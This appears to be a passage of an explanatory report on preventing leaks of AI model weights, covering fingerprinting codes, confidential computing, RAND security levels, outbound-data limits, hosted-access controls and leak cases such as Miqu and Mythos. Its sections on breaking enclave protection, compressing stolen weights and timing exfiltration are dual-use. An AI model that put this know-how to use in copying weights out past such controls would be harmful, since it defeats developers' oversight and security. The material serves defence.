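Boneh and Shaw's basic code, as Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe it, shows how a developer can use the assumption. With four customers, the code has three blocks of bits:

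| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Customer 2 | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Customer 3 | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
| Customer 4 | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

The developer secretly shuffles the positions of the bits, so customers can't tell which block a bit belongs to. If the leaked copy has any 1s in block 1, customer 1 must have taken part in the leak, because nobody else had a 1 there. The evidence against other customers is statistical. Customer 2, for example, is the only one whose bits in block 1 differ from those in block 2, so a group without customer 2 can't treat the two blocks differently except by chance. If block 2 of the leaked copy has far more 1s than block 1, customer 2 almost certainly took part.

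The blocks have to be long to rule out chance, and the total length grows roughly with the cube of the number of customers. Boneh and Shaw also designed a shorter code for cases where only a few customers collude.

### Tardos's code

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) made codes much shorter by using more randomness. For each position in the code, the developer secretly chooses a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1. It then gives each customer a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise.

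When a copy leaks, the developer gives every customer a score based on the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. A customer who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a customer who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). For example, if p is 0.1, a matching 1 is rare and therefore suspicious, so it adds 3 points, while a 0 subtracts a third of a point. An innocent customer's average change is zero:

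0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0

Colluders tend to score higher because the leaked copy's marks came from their copies. The developer accuses anyone who scores above a fixed threshold.

To resist up to c colluders, Tardos's original code needs this many bits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

For three colluders and ε of one in a million, that is 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits, and the threshold is 840 points. An innocent customer's score is typically within about 112 points of zero (the square root of 12,600), so a false accusation is very unlikely.

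But ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent customer. With 1,000 innocent customers, the chance of accusing at least one could be as high as one in a thousand. To keep the overall chance at one in a million, the developer must divide ε by 1,000, which raises the length to 100 × 9 × 21 = 18,900 bits. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, also points out that Tardos proved his result only for codes designed to resist at least seven colluders. For seven, the same formula gives 102,900 bits.

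Later researchers shortened the code considerably. Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, give an approximate length of π²c² ln(n/η) for n customers, c of whom collude, where η is the chance of a false accusation. With three colluders, 1,000 customers and η of one in a million, the length is about 1,840 bits. Still, Tardos proved that the length of any such code must grow with the square of the number of colluders.

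### Collusion codes in AI models

*DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) was an early method for putting collusion-resistant codes into a neural network's weights. Its code, which differs from Boneh and Shaw's and from Tardos's, gives every small group of customers a unique pattern of shared 1s. In the paper's seven-customer example, customers 6 and 7 have the codes 1100110 and 1110001. If they average their copies, only the 1s they share remain, leaving 1100000. No other group produces that pattern, so the developer can identify them both.

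With 31 customers, DeepMarks identified every colluder in groups of up to five without accusing anyone innocent. For much larger groups, the detection rate fell to about 19%. The tests used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how well DeepMarks would work on today's language models.

Tardos's code is harder to fit into a model than into a film, which has many scenes to mark. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing fingerprints may hold too few bits. Fernandez's three methods together store only 1,280 bits in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. For image generators, the diffusion paper instead proposes marking the copies so that a model made by combining them doesn't work. This could prevent some leaks, whereas a tracing code helps only after a leak.

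Secret questions can hold a longer code. If a 1 in the code means that a copy has learned a particular question-and-answer pair, an 18,900-bit Tardos code would need about 9,450 pairs in each copy, well below the 24,576 that Nasery and colleagues added. But the marking assumption may fail in a model, because combining two copies could produce an answer that neither copy gave on its own. *BlackCATT* (2026), which reads Tardos codes from a classifier's answers, depends on the same assumption.

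Longer codes can also make a model less accurate. *ZK-Trace* (2026) tested fingerprints on small models and identified the source in all 400 trials with 40 participants and a single leaker. A version designed to resist collusion by three participants reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on satellite-navigation data and 6.1 on a standard set of photographs, which a paying customer might reasonably object to.

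*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test on language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. The paper's method, PPMoE, makes the router choose a particular expert when a request begins with a secret phrase. The standard version uses 16 phrases with four possible experts for each, which gives about 4.3 billion different codes.

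The developer first trains 64 small adjustments to the weights, one for each combination of phrase and expert. It then builds each customer's copy by adding 16 of them, without any more training. It can later read that copy's fingerprint from the router's choices, the weights or the model's answers.

Colluders averaged their copies, and the table shows the largest group in which PPMoE identified every member in every trial. The results were the same for all five models in the study.

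| Adjustments trained | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 192 | 64 | 50 | 20 |

This result is impressive because few developers have to worry about 50 customers colluding. But averaging is only one way to combine copies, and the developer needed the leaked weights to trace the colluders. The method also could not have marked Miqu, because Miqu was not a mixture-of-experts model.

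### Do the marks survive ordinary changes?

A leaked model may have changed a lot by the time the developer examines it. The Miqu files were quantized, and hobbyists soon fine-tuned and merged them.

Quantization is the least worrying of these changes. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues could recover nearly all of their marks from a LLaMA model quantized to 3 bits per weight if they took the time to examine the full weights. Liu and colleagues tested more recent models with up to 30 billion weights, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. At 4 bits, they recovered every code by examining the weights and at least 84.4% of each model's code positions from its answers alone.

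Whether a mark survives fine-tuning depends on the method, so a developer can't assume that one will last just because a similar one did. After ordinary fine-tuning, PPMoE still recovered at least 98% of the code positions from the router's choices. *DNF* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets. Instructional fingerprints still worked 100% of the time, but HashChain, another method based on secret questions, fell to 0%. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reported that most of its fingerprints survived training on general instructions and on medical conversations.

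There is less evidence on merging. *DNF* blended marked models with others of the same design, such as Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version, and found that instructional fingerprints survived better than the other methods it used for comparison. Methods that recognise a model without a hidden mark also vary in how well they work after merging. On the merged model in *AttnDiff*, an earlier method called ProFlingo scored similarity to the three parents at only 0.28 to 0.40, far below the scores from the paper's own method. Both papers were written to promote new methods, so a developer that expects hobbyists to merge its model should run its own tests.

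Removing parts of a model can also hide a fingerprint from one test but not another. When Liu and colleagues deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, they could read only 69% to 77% of the code positions from the router's choices, but could still read all of them from the weights.

PPMoE's fingerprints also reduce accuracy. The marked models kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one of them, Moonlight, fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on school mathematics problems. None of these tests used models as large as today's largest or involved a determined expert with plenty of time and money.

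### What does a match prove?

Suppose Tarn finds its model online and the fingerprint matches Halloway's copy. Any of the six Halloway engineers who could open that file might have uploaded it, or a hacker might have stolen it from Halloway. Tarn could narrow the search by giving each engineer a differently marked copy, but an engineer could still leak a colleague's copy. The access logs that Halloway has to keep may be better evidence of who copied the file.

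Halloway could also point out that Tarn once had the marked copy, so a Tarn employee might have leaked it. Or Halloway could claim that Tarn assigned it the code after seeing the leaked file. Tarn can answer that claim by giving an independent party a sealed list of customers and codes before it delivers any copies. The claim that an employee leaked the copy is harder to answer, so Tarn should delete each marked copy after delivery and record who handled it.

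A low false-match rate makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the match, but theft, framing and a leak at Tarn all remain possible.

Boneh and Shaw expected the threat of detection to deter people from releasing copies. That works only if people know their copy is marked and fear the consequences of being caught. Mensch publicly mentioned Miqu's watermark only after the leak, and the employee may not have known about it. Tarn should therefore tell everyone with access that each copy is different, without explaining how.

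A fingerprint also can't identify the customer until the leaked copy turns up. If a Halloway engineer sold the file privately and Tarn had a 20% chance of finding it, Halloway would pay at most $800,000 on average for staying silent (20% of the $4 million it owes for an unreported leak), even with a perfect fingerprint. Reporting the leak would cost $1 million, so Halloway would save money on average by keeping quiet.

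## Which access controls would have stopped these releases?

Hosted access would have prevented the Miqu and LLaMA leaks, because nobody outside Mistral or Meta would have had a model file to upload. It did not prevent the Sora and Mythos leaks, because outsiders were already using both models through hosted access. Checks on who may use which model and limits on how much one account can do might have helped in those cases.

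### Four ways to deliver a model

How easily an outsider can leak a model depends mostly on which computer holds the weights and who runs it. The table starts with the least exposed arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can copy the weights | Who can switch the model off | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer's staff and its cloud provider | The developer | A quick start, with no hardware to buy |
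| Model in a partner's cloud account | The account's administrators and the cloud provider | The partner | Data stays in an account the partner controls |
| Encrypted weights on the customer's hardware | Nobody at the customer, unless they defeat the encryption | The developer, by withholding the key | Data stays in the building, and answers arrive faster |
| Plain copy of the weights | Anyone who can open the file | The customer | Independence, including freedom to modify the model |

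According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in 2023 that it gave most outsiders hosted access so that its weights and source code "remain controlled". With hosted access, customers have to send their data to somebody else's servers, and they lose the model if the developer withdraws it.

A company that wants to keep its data in its own cloud account can ask the developer to install the model there, but the account's administrators can then usually copy the weights like any other file. The cloud provider may also have access to them. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes one of the Canadian developer's services, notes that in ordinary hosting the infrastructure provider can read anything in a computer's memory. The risk is smaller when the partner is a cloud company selling hosted access, as Microsoft was for Mistral, because the final customers have no access to the weights.

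Encrypted weights on a customer's hardware can be safer than unencrypted weights in a cloud account, since an administrator can't just copy them. They come later in the table because the customer has the machine and can take it apart.

### RAND's security levels

Many current plans for protecting weights build on a report by RAND (2024), *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop:

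1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. most operations by the world's leading cyber powers
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those powers

Insiders were behind most of the releases in this history, so level 3 is the relevant level. A developer at level 2 encrypts its weights and logs who uses them, but RAND warned that this level does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks. At level 3, even approved users never get direct read access to the weights and instead work through software that makes copying difficult. A developer that gives a customer a plain copy therefore falls short of level 3, however well it guards its own servers.

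Developers have since adopted some of these measures. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. In 2026, RAND extended its framework from weights to research know-how and listed 44 ways to steal that know-how.

The most ambitious successor, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a draft standard for level 5 developed with security staff from several AI companies. It would keep the most capable models on a network with no outside connections, for the developer's own research. Ordinary customers and partners would have no access to them.

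### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing could let a customer run a model on its own machine without being able to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design. If the fictional developer Tarn used it for the broker Halloway, it would work like this:

1. Tarn encrypts the weights and sends Halloway the encrypted file. It keeps the decryption key on a key server.
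2. Halloway's computer starts a small loader program in an enclave, an area of memory that other software can't read. Even the computer's operating system can't look inside.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the loader, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash with a secret key of its own. This signed report, called an attestation, proves which program is running on genuine hardware.
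4. The loader sends the report to Tarn's key server. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program Tarn approved. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
5. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. Only the answers leave the enclave.

Large models run mainly on graphics chips, so the protection must cover them too. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a server that uses keys built in at manufacture to prove that its AMD processor and Nvidia H100 are both genuine and in confidential mode.

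A Halloway engineer who copied the disk would get only an encrypted file. Tarn could also prevent the model from restarting by withholding the key. A model that was already running would continue unless Tarn had designed the loader to check in regularly.

If Halloway ran the key server, the encryption would be nearly pointless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if Tarn rented one from a cloud company, someone who took over Tarn's account could make a simple edit to give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. Tarn could build its own, but that is difficult to do securely. For levels 4 and 5, RAND wants the enclave to generate the key and never release it. That protects better against theft but would make it harder for Tarn to switch the model off remotely.

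### How the protection can fail

The main weakness is vulnerability to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attack can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can forge a report that the approved loader is running, and the key server would have no basis for rejecting it. According to SC Media, the attack needs only cheap, off-the-shelf electronics, and neither chipmaker plans to issue a fix.

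An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre, but Halloway's server is in Halloway's own building. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial confidential computing is not designed to stop physical attacks. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of their protection, so breaking the processor's security can expose the graphics chip too.

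Encryption would still have made the Miqu leak much harder. The employee apparently only had to copy a file and upload it. To leak encrypted weights, they would have had to attach a probe to their employer's server, which takes skill and is hard to explain as over-enthusiasm.

Software mistakes can also undo the protection. If the key server still accepts an old version of the loader with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version. Tarn and Halloway also have to agree on who builds the loader, because Halloway could add code that exports the weights and Tarn could add code that copies the insurance claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the loader from the same source code and check that the results are identical.

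Their design covers running a model but not training it further. Halloway wants to adapt Tarn's model to its claims records, so it would need a more complicated system.

### Protecting the customer's data instead

Several companies now use confidential computing commercially, but mostly to protect customers' data from the host. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service runs the model in a protected virtual machine. A separate Intel service checks the attestation, and the customer can see the result before sending any data, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Google Cloud offers software that lets an app check a server in a similar way. It is also working with Apple to extend Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing users' requests privately, to Google's data centres.

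These services could prevent leaks indirectly. Many customers want the weights to avoid sending out private data. If Halloway could verify that nobody at the hosting company can read its claims records, it might accept hosted access instead of needing a copy of the model. The hardware would also be in a data centre that Halloway's staff can't enter, which makes a physical attack much less likely. For a model like Miqu, this is probably a better use of confidential computing than locking the weights inside a machine the customer owns.

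Private hosting would not satisfy any regulators or clients who insist that data stay on the customer's premises, and it would not help a customer that fears losing access to the model.

### How quickly can a model leave?

A 4-bit copy of a model the size of Miqu takes up 35 GB. Over a line that carries 100 megabits per second, the transfer time is:

35 GB × 8 = 280 gigabits = 280,000 megabits

280,000 ÷ 100 = 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes

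An employee could upload the model during a lunch break. Limiting how much data can leave the computer would make this much harder. The table applies three limits that RAND suggested to the model file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 35 GB to leave |
|---|---|
| None, on a 100-megabit line | 47 minutes |
| 1 GB per month for each researcher | almost 3 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 10 years |
| 5% of the model's size per year | 20 years |

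A limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. A developer can also require every outgoing message to match an incoming request, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends, so that a compromised server can't start sending data by itself.

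A developer has to base the limit on the smallest useful copy of the model rather than on the stored file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could compress weights far more than ordinary users do, because they can repair the damage with further training. That could cut the time a theft takes from months to days. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored version. Under that assumption, a limit of 400 KB per hour protects the 35 GB file for one year instead of ten.

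RAND suggested the monthly quota for bigger models, of about 1,000 GB, and for at most 50 accounts. Someone who took over all 50 accounts could remove a 35 GB model in three weeks.

A limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for ordinary use. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user generates 10 pages of text a day, which is about 5,000 words or roughly 30 KB. At that rate, Halloway's 200 employees would need 6 MB a day. A limit of 400 KB per hour allows only 3.2 MB in an eight-hour working day, but ordinary compression would probably make the text fit.

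Limits on outbound data work less well for image models. In August 2022, Stable Diffusion's testers were making 1.7 million images a day. At around half a megabyte each, that is 850 GB a day, or about 200 times the size of the roughly 4 GB model. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would have let the weights out within minutes.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests stricter limits for more capable language models. The strongest model would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker one, which would write the full text for the user.

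Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate work. Anthropic has since introduced preliminary limits. It says that doing so forced it to learn how data was flowing out of its systems, which also helped it detect attacks.

Mistral could not have enforced limits on its customer's network because it did not control that network. Even an enforced network limit would not stop someone from copying the model onto a USB stick.

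### Controls on hosted access

With hosted access, each person should have their own credential. The developer can then tell who is making each request and does not have to suspend everyone, as OpenAI did after the Sora protest.

On every request, a server should also check separately that the credential is genuine and that its owner may use the requested model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Discord group guessed the address of Mythos with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. If the contractor whose access the group used had no permission for Mythos, the second check would have blocked the group even with the right address.

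A hard-to-guess address is not an access control. Addresses appear in logs, browser histories and messages, and companies tend to name things predictably. Anyone who learns the address can pass it on, and the developer can't revoke one person's access without changing the address for everybody.

The Next Web similarly concluded that it is risky to rely on a vendor's environment instead of technical controls to restrict a model. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, viewed the arrangement more favourably. Its bulletin on the incident, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), describes Project Glasswing as restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments "with strong access controls". If press accounts are right, at least one of those environments was less secure than the bulletin suggests.

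Short-lived keys expire after perhaps an hour, and the user's software must then authenticate again to get a new one. They help most against accidental leaks. Marko Elez's xAI key still worked the day after he learned of his mistake, but a one-hour key would have expired before many people saw it. Short-lived keys do little against someone who wants to share access, because a relay can request a new key every hour.

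A cap on each account works better against a relay. If OpenAI had let each Sora tester make 50 clips a day, a public page running on ten testers' credentials would have stopped at 500 clips a day, even if nobody at OpenAI had noticed it. RAND recommends limiting requests per credential to prevent people from extracting a model through its answers, and the limit also makes an account less useful to share.

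Monitoring can catch some of what the caps miss. A relay's requests may all come from one computer, so the developer would see a single artist apparently making videos day and night. The Mythos group would have been harder to spot because it was small. Possible signs include use of a contractor's account outside working hours or for work unrelated to the contractor's assignment.

Contractors' accounts need regular review because people change jobs and projects. RAND recommends that permissions expire unless someone renews them, and that suppliers with access to sensitive material be as secure as the developer. A developer could send each contractor a monthly list of its active users and close every account that the contractor doesn't confirm. It could also keep each unreleased model in a separate environment, so that a worker assigned to one can't reach the others.

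### Which control would have worked where?

| Control | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Miqu | LLaMA | Sora | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Prevented, if Stability AI ran the servers | Prevented | Prevented | Already in place | Already in place |
| Encrypted weights | No difference | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | No difference | No difference |
| Limits on outgoing data | No difference | Prevented, if the customer enforced them | No difference | No difference | No difference |
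| Permission check on every request | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Prevented, if the contractor had no permission for Mythos |
| Short-lived keys | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Probably no difference |
| Usage caps and monitoring | No difference | No difference | No difference | Shortened | Possibly shortened |
| Review of contractors' accounts | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | Possibly prevented |

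Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not fit the table well. Runway co-developed the model, and one of its researchers had helped lead the work, so Stability AI could hardly have limited Runway to hosted access without ending the collaboration. If it had done so anyway, Stability AI would have won the dispute by holding the only copy, although Runway probably had the better claim to publish. Access controls let whoever runs the servers decide whether to release a model, so partners still need a contract specifying who has the right to make that decision.

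The table credits encryption with preventing releases that it could not have prevented at the time. In mid-2024, after both the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, RAND still said that confidential computing on GPUs might not be ready for production. Meta would also have had to support special hardware at hundreds of universities.

A more practical option for Meta was to let researchers run their own code on its servers and limit the output. RAND recommends this for people who need more freedom than ordinary hosted access allows. The smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, takes up 3.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. With a limit of 400 KB per hour, one researcher would have needed a year to copy it out, and by then Meta had released Llama 2 to everyone.

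### What do the controls cost?

Controls on hosted access are the easiest to adopt. Individual credentials, permission checks and expiring keys are standard practice in other industries, and a developer that already runs a hosted service can add them without removing anything useful to honest customers.

Protecting the weights is much more expensive. For level 3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. That would be a heavy burden for a start-up as young as Mistral was. Researchers also lose some tools, because popular software for debugging and studying models requires access to all the weights.

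Tarn can use its agreement with Halloway to decide how much to spend on access controls. With six engineers able to open the file, the estimated chance of a leak was 0.6%. If a leak would cost Tarn $4 million, the expected loss is $24,000, so even a perfect control is worth at most that much for this one customer. The calculation would be very different for a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, because most of the damage would fall on people outside the contract.

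### How long is secrecy worth keeping?

A developer might object that these access controls aren't worth the effort because public models soon rival a secret one. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Miqu's lead over models that anyone could legally download did not last much longer than that.

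This is a strong objection for commercial secrets. Tarn would waste money guarding a model for a year if customers could download an equally good one after four months. But the gap exists partly because developers keep their best weights private. If someone leaked the best closed model tomorrow, the gap would disappear immediately, and rivals could build on the leaked weights.

The risk of misuse depends on how quickly defenders can prepare. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in common software, defenders need 90 days to fix them, and an equally capable open model will appear after 120 days. If the new model stays secret, defenders finish 30 days before the open model appears. If it leaks on day 30, criminals have 60 days to exploit the flaws before defenders finish fixing them.

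Defenders may need longer than that. Fortune (2026) reported after the Mythos leak that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. Users also have to receive a fix before it protects them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page featured a report on GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

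That result also shows that secrecy has limited benefit. Six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, people could already use an open model for some of the same kind of work, though starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Keeping a model secret gives people time to repair software, but it helps little if nobody uses that time.

If Halloway trains its copy on insurance claims, anyone who knows how to extract training data may be able to recover details of those claims from the new weights. A client's medical history will still be private long after the model is obsolete, so Halloway should keep protecting its adapted copy even when Tarn no longer cares about the original.
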